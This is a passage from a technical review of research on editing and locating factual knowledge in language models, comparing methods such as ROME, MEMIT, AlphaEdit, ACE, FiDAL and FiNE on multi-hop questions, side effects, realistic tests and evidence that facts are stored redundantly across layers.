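| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Before any edit, GPT-J answered only 40.5 per cent of the chained questions correctly, although it could recall every fact involved. Accuracy should have stayed near 40 per cent after editing, but it fell to 7 or 8 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also tested 1,868 chains based on real changes to Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. MEND did better on these, answering 16.0 per cent of the chained questions correctly, but ROME and MEMIT did even worse than on the invented edits. With ROME, GPT-J recalled every edited fact,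 but its accuracy on the chained questions fell from 34.3 to 0.3 per cent.

Writing out the steps helped, but ROME still reached only about half of the unedited model's score on the invented edits. It should have closed most of the gap if the edited model's only difficulty were combining facts without writing out the steps. Wording may be another obstacle, because ROME takes its key from the name in the edit prompt, here "United Kingdom", while the question about the spouse says "British".

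Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" new facts into the weights instead of integrating them. Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in an external list. The model splits a question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each, retrieves the most similar edited fact and checks whether it contradicts the draft. When the list held the edits for one chain at a time, GPT-J scored 38.9 per cent with MeLLo, close to the unedited model's score. When it held the edits for all 3,000 chains, GPT-J scored 14.2 per cent with MeLLo and 5.4 per cent with MEMIT.

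### Where the second step happens

The Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a model identifying an unnamed state in order to name its capital. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured where in the network such steps occur, using prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out which entity a hidden state represents, they copied it into a second prompt that led the model to describe the entity in words. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate entity (here John Lennon, read at "Imagine") first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer (here Yoko Ono, read at the last token) at layer 16.9. These averages cover only the questions where the method could read the entity, which were 49 and 71 per cent respectively of those the model got right.

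"Hopping Too Late" attributes many failures to the model completing the first step too late. If the model identifies Lennon in a late layer, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. The researchers tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the computation continue, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper estimate of what a second pass can do, because the researchers tried many pairs for each question and counted any success.

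The order of steps that Biran and colleagues found directly affects editing, although they did not edit their models. ROME's edit sits in an early-to-middle MLP layer and responds to the subject's name. If the edited fact is the second step of a question, the prompt never mentions its subject. The model has to work out that subject, and it often does so in layers above the edited one, after the computation has already passed the new weights.

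In an example from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model edited to change Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. In unedited GPT-J, they found that the unnamed subject ("Spain" in the Picasso question) was most visible at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the subject at that token in layers 17 to 19 made the answer less probable, while suppressing an irrelevant word had no clear effect. A similar test suggested that the model looks up the second fact in MLP layers 17 to 21, though it measured the effect on each layer's own output, not on the final answer. Because MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in this model, Zhang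 and colleagues add a second edit in deeper layers, computed from a two-step prompt, and report a significant improvement on chained questions.

Depth cannot be the whole explanation. In RippleEdits, the edited fact is the first step in Compositionality I and the second step in Compositionality II. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9 per cent on Compositionality I and 37.7 per cent on Compositionality II. If the lack of a deeper edit were the main obstacle, the score on Compositionality II should be clearly lower.

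Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, look for individual neurons. They distinguish value neurons, which raise the probability of the answer, from query neurons, whose main effect is to activate value neurons in later layers. A value neuron's score is the amount that its output vector v adds to the log-probability of the answer w:

score = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

where h is the hidden state before the addition. A query neuron's score is the product of its output vector with the input weights of a later neuron, which is large if the first neuron helps to activate the second. When Yang, Fan and colleagues set the top 100 query neurons to zero in two GPT-J layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell by 46.2 and 61.9 per cent. The number of active value neurons in the next layers fell too, in one case from 33 to 7.

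Their method, ACE, ranks the layers by these scores, edits the deeper value layers with multi-step prompts, and then edits the query layers. They tested it on MQuAKE chains that the unedited models answered almost perfectly, so the scores below are not comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of chained questions answered correctly.

| Method | GPT-J, all chains | GPT-J, one edit in the chain | GPT-J, four edits | Qwen3-8B, all chains |
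|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.0 | 44.5 | 5.1 | 28.8 |
| MEMIT | 38.6 | 64.3 | 8.2 | 18.7 |
| PMET, a refinement of MEMIT | 37.0 | 49.3 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| ACE | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.3 | 58.2 |

The paper reports that ACE gains 9.44 points over PMET in GPT-J and 37.46 in Qwen3-8B. Its gains over the best of the other methods in each model are 7.9 and 29.5 points. ACE's advantage in GPT-J comes from chains with several edits, and MEMIT did much better with a single edit. Some of the paper's account of the mechanism is also doubtful, since it places GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30 and the model has only 28 layers. But leaving out the two most important value layers reduced ACE's accuracy by 27 per cent in GPT-J and 40 per cent in Qwen3-8B, so the deeper edits do contribute.

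### Damage to nearby facts

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6 per cent of the relation-specificity questions in RippleEdits. It had answered all of them correctly before the edit, which should not have affected them. CounterFact's neighbourhood score had missed this damage because it tests other subjects, and the worst damage is to other facts about the same subject. Liu and colleagues' example of Marco Reus's wife shows the same problem. Tests on other subjects can also be too lenient. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoelscher-Obermaier and others, which proposed a stricter specificity benchmark and found that existing methods do poorly on it.

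The overlap between keys in ROME's formula would produce such side effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly traces them to correlations in the model's internal space. On this account, an edit may damage facts whose vectors lie close to that of the edited fact, even if people might see no connection between them, so a test set built from a knowledge graph would miss some of the damage. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a related measure of the desirable effects that compares the gradients of the edited fact with those of facts that should change with it.

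AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) is designed to prevent the interference by confining each update to a "null space", the set of directions that the keys of the protected facts do not use. In the earlier two-dimensional example of ROME, the key at right angles to the edited one kept its output exactly, and AlphaEdit aims for this result with all protected keys at once. It can only protect facts whose keys are in its sample, and it does not update other facts that follow from the new one.

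### Realistic tests and long sequences

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits work when a model has to produce the answer by itself. They collected 19,249 questions from three datasets, used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, and then asked those questions again. In Llama 2, six methods succeeded in 38.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with the roughly 96 per cent typically reported in earlier tests.

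The usual tests differ from ordinary use in four ways. One test question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola".

- Most editing studies use teacher forcing, which means that they feed the model the correct words so far. The model receives "Horacio" and has only to predict "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name.
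- They cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so nobody sees what the model would have said next.
- They give credit for each matching token, so a wrong answer can earn a partial score.
- They use the same bare question for the edit and the test, without the instructions that normally precede a question.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* replaced all four. The model wrote its own answer until it stopped, and another language model judged whether the answer was right. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on the edited question across all methods and three models.

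| Questions | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 |
| New question set | 95.6 | 38.9 |

Scores also dropped on the two older datasets, so the new questions were not the main cause. Teacher forcing and the cut-off inflated the scores most. Results also varied widely between methods. In Llama 2, GRACE and WISE, which add memory modules to the model, scored 1.2 and 21.6 per cent on the new questions, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong statements. The other four methods averaged 52 per cent, with ROME at 58.5. In Llama 3, ROME reached 69.1 per cent. A single edit often works in ordinary use, but far less reliably than the 2022 results suggested.

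Long sequences of edits did much worse, with an average success rate of about 10 per cent in the realistic test after 1,000 successive edits to the same model. This study used the corrected version of ROME, so the error in the original code does not explain the low rate. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the corrected version had kept almost all of a long series of edits, but they measured only whether the new object was more probable than the old one. A model can pass that test and still be unable to write a correct answer.

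A single edit can damage the whole model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text after separate ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. It rose from 17.8 to 44.5 on average and exceeded one million in extreme cases. The same edits hardly affected Llama 3.2, where perplexity went from 9.46 to 9.59. After 1,000 MEMIT edits made at once, GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 17.9.

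### Recovering the original fact

Holmov and colleagues mainly asked whether the old fact survives an edit. Youssef and colleagues had already restored many old answers by deleting the largest components of each edited matrix. *One Mask to Rule Them All* tests whether a single fixed set of weights could restore the old answers for every edit.

For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits from ten CounterFact relations and trained one mask for all of them. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and trained the mask on one of the edited layers. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix, and each zero deletes the weight at that position. They trained the mask to make the original object more probable than the new one, to delete few weights, and to keep the model's predictions close to the unedited model's. They then applied each mask to edits it had not seen,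 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. The table's last two columns give the percentage of these edits for which the model again preferred the original object and the percentage for which its top prediction was the same as before the edit.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted in one edited layer (%) | Original object preferred | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
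| ROME | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original object in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. Different edits therefore depend largely on the same positions in the matrix. The test edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so it is less certain that the mask would reverse other kinds of edits.

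Deleting an edited weight removes both its original value and the change the edit made to it. Deleting these weights still brought back the old answer, so the information behind it must have survived elsewhere, in the rest of the layer or in other layers.

Holmov and colleagues split the logit of the answer into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in the following layers then contributed much more than usual. MLP layers above the edited one behaved much the same for old and new facts. The mask removed the extra attention. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact's retrieval by drawing attention to a much stronger signal, rather than overwriting the fact. This fits how ROME chooses its new value, which only has to outweigh whatever else favours the old answer.

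They also kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, which is too strong because more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. They also argue that suppression explains why edits fail to reach related facts. This is plausible, since a question that reaches the old fact by another route would avoid the suppression, but their experiments compare only the old and new answers to the edited prompts.

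### What should a correct edit change?

All of these tests depend on knowing which answers an edit should change. Hase and others objected in 2024 that the field has no agreed standard for this, and the benchmarks support their objection. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language spoken there, but a city can change countries and keep its language. They wrote their rules for what follows from an edit by hand, one relation at a time, and each rule involves a similar judgement.

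An example from MQuAKE makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edited model should then answer "Beijing" when asked in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. But Watt died in 1819, so a model that accepted the edit might reasonably conclude that the film's creator was a different James Watt with a different employer. Zhong and colleagues also had to correct their test set in 2024 because edits for different questions contradicted one another.

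Holmov and colleagues propose that an edited model should describe a coherent world in which the new fact is true. This rules out a model that names Lyon as the capital of France in one answer and Paris in the next, but it does not specify which of the many coherent worlds with Lyon as the capital the model should describe. The government might have moved there last year, for example, or might never have sat in Paris. Tests for damage face the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues did not check distant facts, partly because they saw no automatic way to decide which ones an edit should leave unchanged.

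The objection is weaker for real updates, because we can check what else changed instead of reasoning about an imaginary world. When Sunak became prime minister, for example, the prime minister's spouse became Akshata Murty. ROME's score of 0.3 per cent on MQuAKE's real updates is therefore a clear failure.

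## Evidence that facts are stored redundantly, 2024 to 2026

When Holmov and colleagues deleted weights that an edit had changed, the old answer usually came back, so some other part of the network could still produce it. A model may therefore hold a fact in more than one place. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested this more directly, starting with the thesis that a few MLP neurons express each fact.

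### Neurons for "these" and "those"

Niu and colleagues tested whether the knowledge-neuron method is specific to facts by applying it to English grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". One set contains 1,000 pairs about "this", "that", "these" and "those". They put each of the set's 283 determiner-noun combinations into all 1,000 sentences, then ran the search on BERT with Dai and colleagues' thresholds.

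Neuron 1094 in layer 9 appeared in the results for every combination with "these" or "those". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". Setting neuron 1094 to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, including "two" and "several", which the search had never used, and of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together more than it reflects a rule of grammar.

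Grammar was about as localized as facts by the method's own measures. The search adjusts the share of prompts on which a neuron has to pass, and this share settled between 62 and 78 per cent for six grammatical test sets and between 52 and 81 per cent for six factual relations. Both kinds of neuron lay in BERT's top layers, but zeroing them seldom changed what BERT preferred. The largest drop reported was in the set described above, where BERT favoured the right determiner in 100 per cent of cases before the change and 94.8 per cent after it.

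Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge. Their experiment does not quite establish that, because a network could use the same layers for grammar and for facts. It does weaken the inference that a short list of neurons for a fact indicates a special store for facts. That inference fails if the same procedure returns an equally short list for the grammatical plural.

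The other 2022 methods also gave less clear results. Causal traces of grammatical prompts in GPT-2 XL did not show separate early and late sites, and neither did many traces of individual facts. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make the model continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edited model wrote "is" about the authors but still wrote "are" about the pilots. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. ROME had evidently changed what the model wrote after a particular string of words.

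### Different neurons for different wordings

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption on GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, the last two with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They located neurons separately for each ParaRel wording of a fact and computed a consistency score:

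consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose three wordings yield the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {a, b, f}. Two of the six neurons, a and b, appear more than once, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. This measure is lenient, because only a would count if a neuron had to appear for every wording.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold, and repeated the classification with three localization methods. All three methods agreed that 42 per cent of the facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in Llama 2 and 77 per cent in Llama 3. The inconsistent facts scored about 0.03 on average. Chen and colleagues also report an extremely significant difference between consistent and inconsistent facts, but this is weak evidence because they had divided the facts by the same score they then compared.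 With Dai and colleagues' method, the "consistent" facts averaged 0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.16 in Llama 3, so even these facts shared only a minority of their neurons across wordings.

A low score could mean that the method is unreliable. If many neurons contribute about equally to an answer, a small change in wording will alter which ones pass the cut-off. Chen and colleagues therefore also erased facts by setting neurons to zero. The table gives their results for Llama 3. All scores except perplexity run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

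| Facts | Neurons set to zero | Erased for the original wording | Erased for other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those of one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those of one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those of all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with high and steady scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

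For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons associated with one wording barely changed the answers to the others. Erasing the neurons associated with all wordings changed more of the answers but doubled the model's perplexity. This is better evidence than the overlap scores, although the erasure worked for only about a third of the original prompts and so left most of the answer's support in place.

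In the last row, Chen and colleagues chose neurons whose attribution scores were high on average over the wordings and varied little between them. Zeroing these neurons generalized as well as erasure did for consistent facts, and did little damage. They present this as support for "query localization", their proposal that neurons belong to a particular wording of a question and not to the fact. The result is at least as good an argument against the strict form of that proposal. If a modest set of neurons affects several wordings of an "inconsistent" fact, the wordings have something in common that the original method was poor at finding.

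The second half of the proposal is that attention selects which neurons respond to a given wording. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the strongest attention scores for a prompt, the activations of that prompt's neurons dropped, while those of other wordings' neurons and of randomly chosen neurons hardly changed. But the other wordings' neurons were already barely active on the prompt, so they had little activation to lose. The result confirms that the neurons depend on input from attention, which any account of recall would predict.

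### One place, several together, or several alternatives

A "localized" fact may be stored in one place, in several places that the model needs together, or in several places that are each enough on their own. These cases differ in what happens when an experimenter disables one place in a normal run or repairs one place in a damaged run.

| Where the fact sits | Disabling one place | Repairing one place in a damaged run |
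|---|---|---|
| One place | Answer lost | Answer returns |
| Several places, all necessary | Answer lost | No effect |
| Several places, any one sufficient | No effect | Answer returns |

Causal tracing only restores activations, and zeroing knowledge neurons only disables them, so neither method alone can distinguish all three cases. An answer may also survive zeroing because the experimenter disabled the wrong neurons.

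Combinations are also possible. For example, either of two groups of layers might be enough to recall a fact, but only if all the layers in that group work together. The number of places where a fact is stored also depends on the unit. A fact that needs four neighbouring layers is stored in several places if one counts layers, but in one place if one counts blocks of layers, as MEMIT in effect does when it spreads an edit over a range.

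### Locking, isolating and searching

Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject's name before the model can state a fact about the subject. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36, and kept only prompts for which the model correctly predicted a one-token answer. For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They work with the states at all the name's tokens, whereas causal tracing restores one token at a time.

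The first operation, locking, finds the layer after which the name needs no further processing. The experimenter copies the name's state after some layer into every higher layer at the same tokens, so later layers cannot change it. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. The stopping layer is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in the example.

Locking gives an upper limit but does not show whether every layer below it matters. The second operation, isolating, tests a candidate path through a few of those layers. It needs a counterfactual prompt, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", with a subject of the same type and length but a different answer. The first layer on the path receives the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly, and each later layer receives the output of the one before it on the path. The skipped layers receive the states from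 the Bill Gates run, so any information that later words pick up from them concerns Gates. If the model still outputs "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

A greedy search then builds the path by making each jump as long as possible:

1. The search feeds the embedding into layer 5, skipping everything below. The model answers "English", so the jump was too long.
2. The highest layer that works is layer 4, which becomes the first step of the path.
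3. Starting from the output of layer 4, the longest successful jump goes to layer 8.
4. The search continues until locking the latest state gives "German", or until it arrives at the stopping layer.

Hochman and colleagues looked for a second path by repeating the search without the limit set by the stopping layer. Without that limit, the jumps can be much longer, and the model may assemble the fact far above the point where it normally does.

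| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stopping layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The name's state is thus usually sufficient within the first sixth of Llama's layers and the first quarter of Qwen's, though the stopping layer for some facts was 15 or even 20. Most facts needed several layers, which is evidence against the claim that a fact is stored in one layer. The Google DeepMind team likewise failed to assign athletes' sports to a single layer.

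The paper also describes the paths as non-contiguous. This is true for Qwen, but in Llama two thirds of the paths use every layer up to their last one, and the average path skips only 0.7 layers. "The first five or six layers" is a fair summary of most of Llama's primary paths.

A layer can be on a path without storing part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues allow that a layer may extract some of the information from the weights, prepare the name so that a later layer can extract the information, or convert the information into a form that the rest of the model can use. Since they patch whole layers, attention included, some steps may only combine "Angela" with "Merkel". To find a step at which the model has put the name together, they copied states into another prompt and checked whether the model could spell out the name. This worked on only 12.9 per cent of Llama's primary paths and 9.1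 per cent of Qwen's, so either models rarely form such a state on the way to a fact or this method rarely detects it.

### When the final state is not enough

Locking leaves the layers below the stopping layer unchanged, so later words can still attend to the name's earlier states. To test how much this matters, Hochman and colleagues copied the final state into all higher layers but filled the lower ones with the counterfactual subject's states. Llama then failed on 44.5 per cent of its facts and Qwen on 56.05 per cent. For about half the facts, therefore, the state after the stopping layer carries only part of what the model uses, and the last token also depends on information that attention collected from the name in the lower layers.

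A further test fed counterfactual input to each layer on the path while restoring the layer's correct output at the name. If the model still answers correctly, the layer only transforms the name's representation. If it doesn't, other tokens also take information from the name at that layer. At least one layer of this second kind appeared in 50.1 per cent of primary paths in Llama and 63.8 per cent in Qwen. About 15 per cent of all paths needed the correct name to pass to other tokens at layer 0, before any layer had processed it. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, since on their hypothesis the model has not yet computed the fact at that point. It could mean that the words after the name help retrieve some facts, in which case a search confined to the name would miss part of the retrieval process.

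### How real are the second paths?

The study's main evidence for redundancy is that four facts in five had a second path. The second path only had to differ from the first, so the two may share layers, though they tended to lie at different depths, as the table shows. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other and found at least one working combination for 35.4 per cent of Llama's prompts and 32.8 per cent of Qwen's. The greedy search returns one path each time and tries only two upper limits, so it probably missed some paths.

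Hochman and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the model ever uses the second path, and that the deeper paths may be "degenerate remnants of the training process". Their intervention sends a name's embedding straight into a layer that normally receives a state only after several earlier layers have processed it. In this respect it resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, where an intervention activates a connection that the model does not otherwise use. A path that the model never uses would still be redundant storage, but it would tell us little about how the model normally recalls facts.

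The depth of the second path also depends on the method. In a control, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the latest state from the path instead of states about the wrong subject. Path lengths hardly changed, but the second path ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information from the wrong subject forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

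Overall, the results best fit the mixed case, in which a fact usually needs several layers together and more than one set of layers can supply it. This is roughly what one would expect from Meng and colleagues' 2022 conjecture if many layers hold interchangeable associations. But the conjecture was that a fact could be stored in any middle layer, and the new evidence is that the weights of many layers already suffice for facts the model learned in ordinary training.

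### An explanation without edits

Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain why tracing a fact did not help Hase and colleagues predict where an edit would work. They suggest that because the name has to pass through several transformations, an edit succeeds by intervening at one of them, which need not be in the layer that holds the knowledge.

They ran no edits, so this remains a proposal. It seems to predict that, for any one fact, edits work better at layers on its path than at layers the path skips, but nobody can check this from the published numbers. The proposal also fits poorly with ROME's edits to GPT-J, which succeeded at every tested layer up to layer 25 of 28. If recall in GPT-J finishes as early as in Llama and Qwen, most of those layers come after the last necessary transformation on the normal path. The second paths might reach some of them, but Hase and colleagues'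 own explanation, that a large enough addition outweighs the other layers, is simpler.

Redundancy would also explain how old answers could return after Holmov and colleagues deleted the edited weights, though their experiments used different models and did not look for redundant paths.

### Edits at the lookup stage

*Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and others, points away from redundant storage. If a network holds spare copies of a fact throughout its layers, it should matter little which layers one edits. The paper reports that it matters a great deal, provided that one locates the layers by their function and tests the edit rigorously enough.

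The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In the main task, the researchers trained each model to assign 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, chosen from baseball, basketball and American football. The loss rewarded the new answers and preserved other facts and ordinary text prediction. In one condition they trained only the fact-lookup stage, which they located with probes for the athlete's sport. For comparison, they trained parts chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation of it, or at random, and also the whole model. They kept the number of trainable weights equal in most conditions.

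They then asked for the facts as multiple-choice questions, a new format. Models edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else, where the edit mostly failed to carry over. Next they tried to recover the old facts by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. If the edit had removed the associations, retraining on the first half should not help the model answer for the second. Retraining recovered as much as 63 per cent of the old answers after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits at the lookup stage.

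A third kind of evidence came from probes, which could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing. Edits to the lookup stage disturbed this information most. *Mechanistic Unlearning* argues that the difference arises because output-based methods such as causal tracing favour the components that extract an attribute and turn it into a word.

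The advantage varied by task, and most choices of where to edit performed about equally when the goal was to make the model associate every player of one sport with golf. In the CounterFact experiments, retraining did not distinguish the methods, because none of the edited models relearned the old facts. CounterFact also has too many possible answers for a simple probe, so a different procedure located its lookup stage by tracing the MLP layers that feed the components responsible for the final answer.

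This evidence counts more against redundancy across distant layers than against redundancy among nearby ones. If any of several distant layers could supply an athlete's sport in normal use, a model edited in its early MLP layers should still be able to recover the old sport from later layers, but it mostly did not. The edit covered several MLP layers at once, so the result is compatible with neighbouring layers holding a fact jointly, or with backup copies that all lie within the edited layers. The researchers also chose one location for all the athletes, and did not show that a particular athlete's sport sits in a particular layer.

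### Choosing a place for each fact

Datta and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a separate layer for each fact. Two recent methods nevertheless choose a location for each edit, with reported improvements.

FiDAL, by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, adds a short trial run before an ordinary edit. It freezes the model and multiplies every entry of each MLP matrix W by a factor close to one:

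new W(i, j) = W(i, j) · (1 + u(i) v(j))

Only the two small vectors u and v are trainable, so the trial takes little compute. After 60 steps of training on the fact, FiDAL computes the Fisher information of these vectors, which measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in them. It then passes the matrix with the highest score, or the highest few, to an existing editing method. Xu and colleagues compared three methods with and without this step on counterfactual edits in Qwen2.5-7B. The second, UnKE, retrains all the weights of one layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

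| Method | Edit success | Aliases of the subject | Reasoning from the new fact | Other valid objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 78.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| MEMIT with FiDAL | 98.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 52.8 |
| UnKE | 99.4 | 76.8 | 35.3 | 48.6 |
| UnKE with FiDAL | 99.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 75.2 | 36.7 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit with FiDAL | 99.2 | 81.4 | 38.8 | 63.4 |

Choosing the layer for each fact, instead of using each method's default layer, improved scores on aliases, reasoning and keeping a subject's other valid objects, such as a second sibling. Edit success hardly changed, as expected with scores already close to the ceiling. However, the default layer may not be the best single layer for this model and dataset, so part of the gain may come from using a better layer on average. There is no comparison with a golden layer of the kind Datta and colleagues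 used. Editing five matrices instead of one raised the alias score from 82.1 to 83.5 but lowered the score for other valid objects from 61.1 to 56.1.

FiNE goes down to single neurons. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, start from a side effect that Liu and colleagues had also described, in which an edit responds to the subject and ignores the relation. They blame the imprecision of causal tracing. FiNE scores every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt by how much it directly favours the answer:

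score = n(k) · (e(t) · w(k))

Here n(k) is the neuron's activation, w(k) is the vector it adds to the running sum, and e(t) is the unembedding row of the answer token t. FiNE takes the highest-scoring neurons in all but the last few layers and learns a small change to each one's output vector. Because the last token comes after the relation, the chosen neurons can differ between relations.

Pan and colleagues report that FiNE clearly outperforms methods based on causal tracing in GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3, mainly because it better preserves unrelated facts. The datasets they chose suit this comparison because almost all their tests for side effects keep the subject and change the relation, a case that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts leave out. But FiNE also changes fewer weights than ROME and trains them with a different loss, so its lead doesn't isolate the effect of better localization.

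FiNE also selects the kind of component that *Mechanistic Unlearning* warns against editing. Its high-scoring neurons directly promote the answer word at the end of the prompt, where the model may already have retrieved the fact. Editing there can confine a change to one relation, while editing the lookup stage can carry a change over to new formats. The better location depends on which of these an editor wants, and the model may still be able to recover the old answer from elsewhere after either edit.

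## Facts a model holds but does not state, 2024 to 2026

The old answers that came back after edits show that a model can hold one fact while stating another. The 2019 definition, which counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly, misses such cases. From 2024, researchers looked for unstated facts in models' hidden states. In 2026 they also measured these facts from behaviour alone, in large models whose weights are not public.

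### Judging from the name alone

If the state at the last subject token gathers what a model knows about the subject, it should show how much the model knows before the model answers anything. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this with a probe called KEEN:

1. They gave the model a neutral text such as "This document describes Napoleon" and recorded the state at the last token of the name, in three adjacent layers about three quarters of the way up.
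2. They rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1 across all subjects and averaged the three layers into one vector z.
3. They computed a score σ(θ · z), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They chose the weights θ to bring the score as close as possible to the share of questions about that subject that the model answered correctly.

The data covered 3,472 subjects with an average of 5.3 questions each, and the test subjects did not appear in training. Across six models, the score's correlation with measured accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, compared with only 0.25 to 0.32 for a subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. In two models, the method also predicted what share of the claims in a generated biography would be true, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

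A correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variance in accuracy. The score also applies to a subject as a whole, so it can suggest that a model knows about half of what people ask about Napoleon, but not whether it knows which military academy he attended.

The probe learns to predict accuracy, so cases where its score and the model's accuracy differ are more informative. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. Accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score for it by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of these other subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24. Copying the subject's states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, which skips the layers between, brought accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original level. The fine-tuned model still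 held the facts, but its later layers had kept it from stating them. The researchers picked these 85 subjects because score and accuracy disagreed, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Knowledge as ranking

A single answer is a poor basis for deciding what a model knows, because it depends on the wording of the question and on how the software picks each token. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead asked whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collected many candidate answers, gave each a score and computed

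K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

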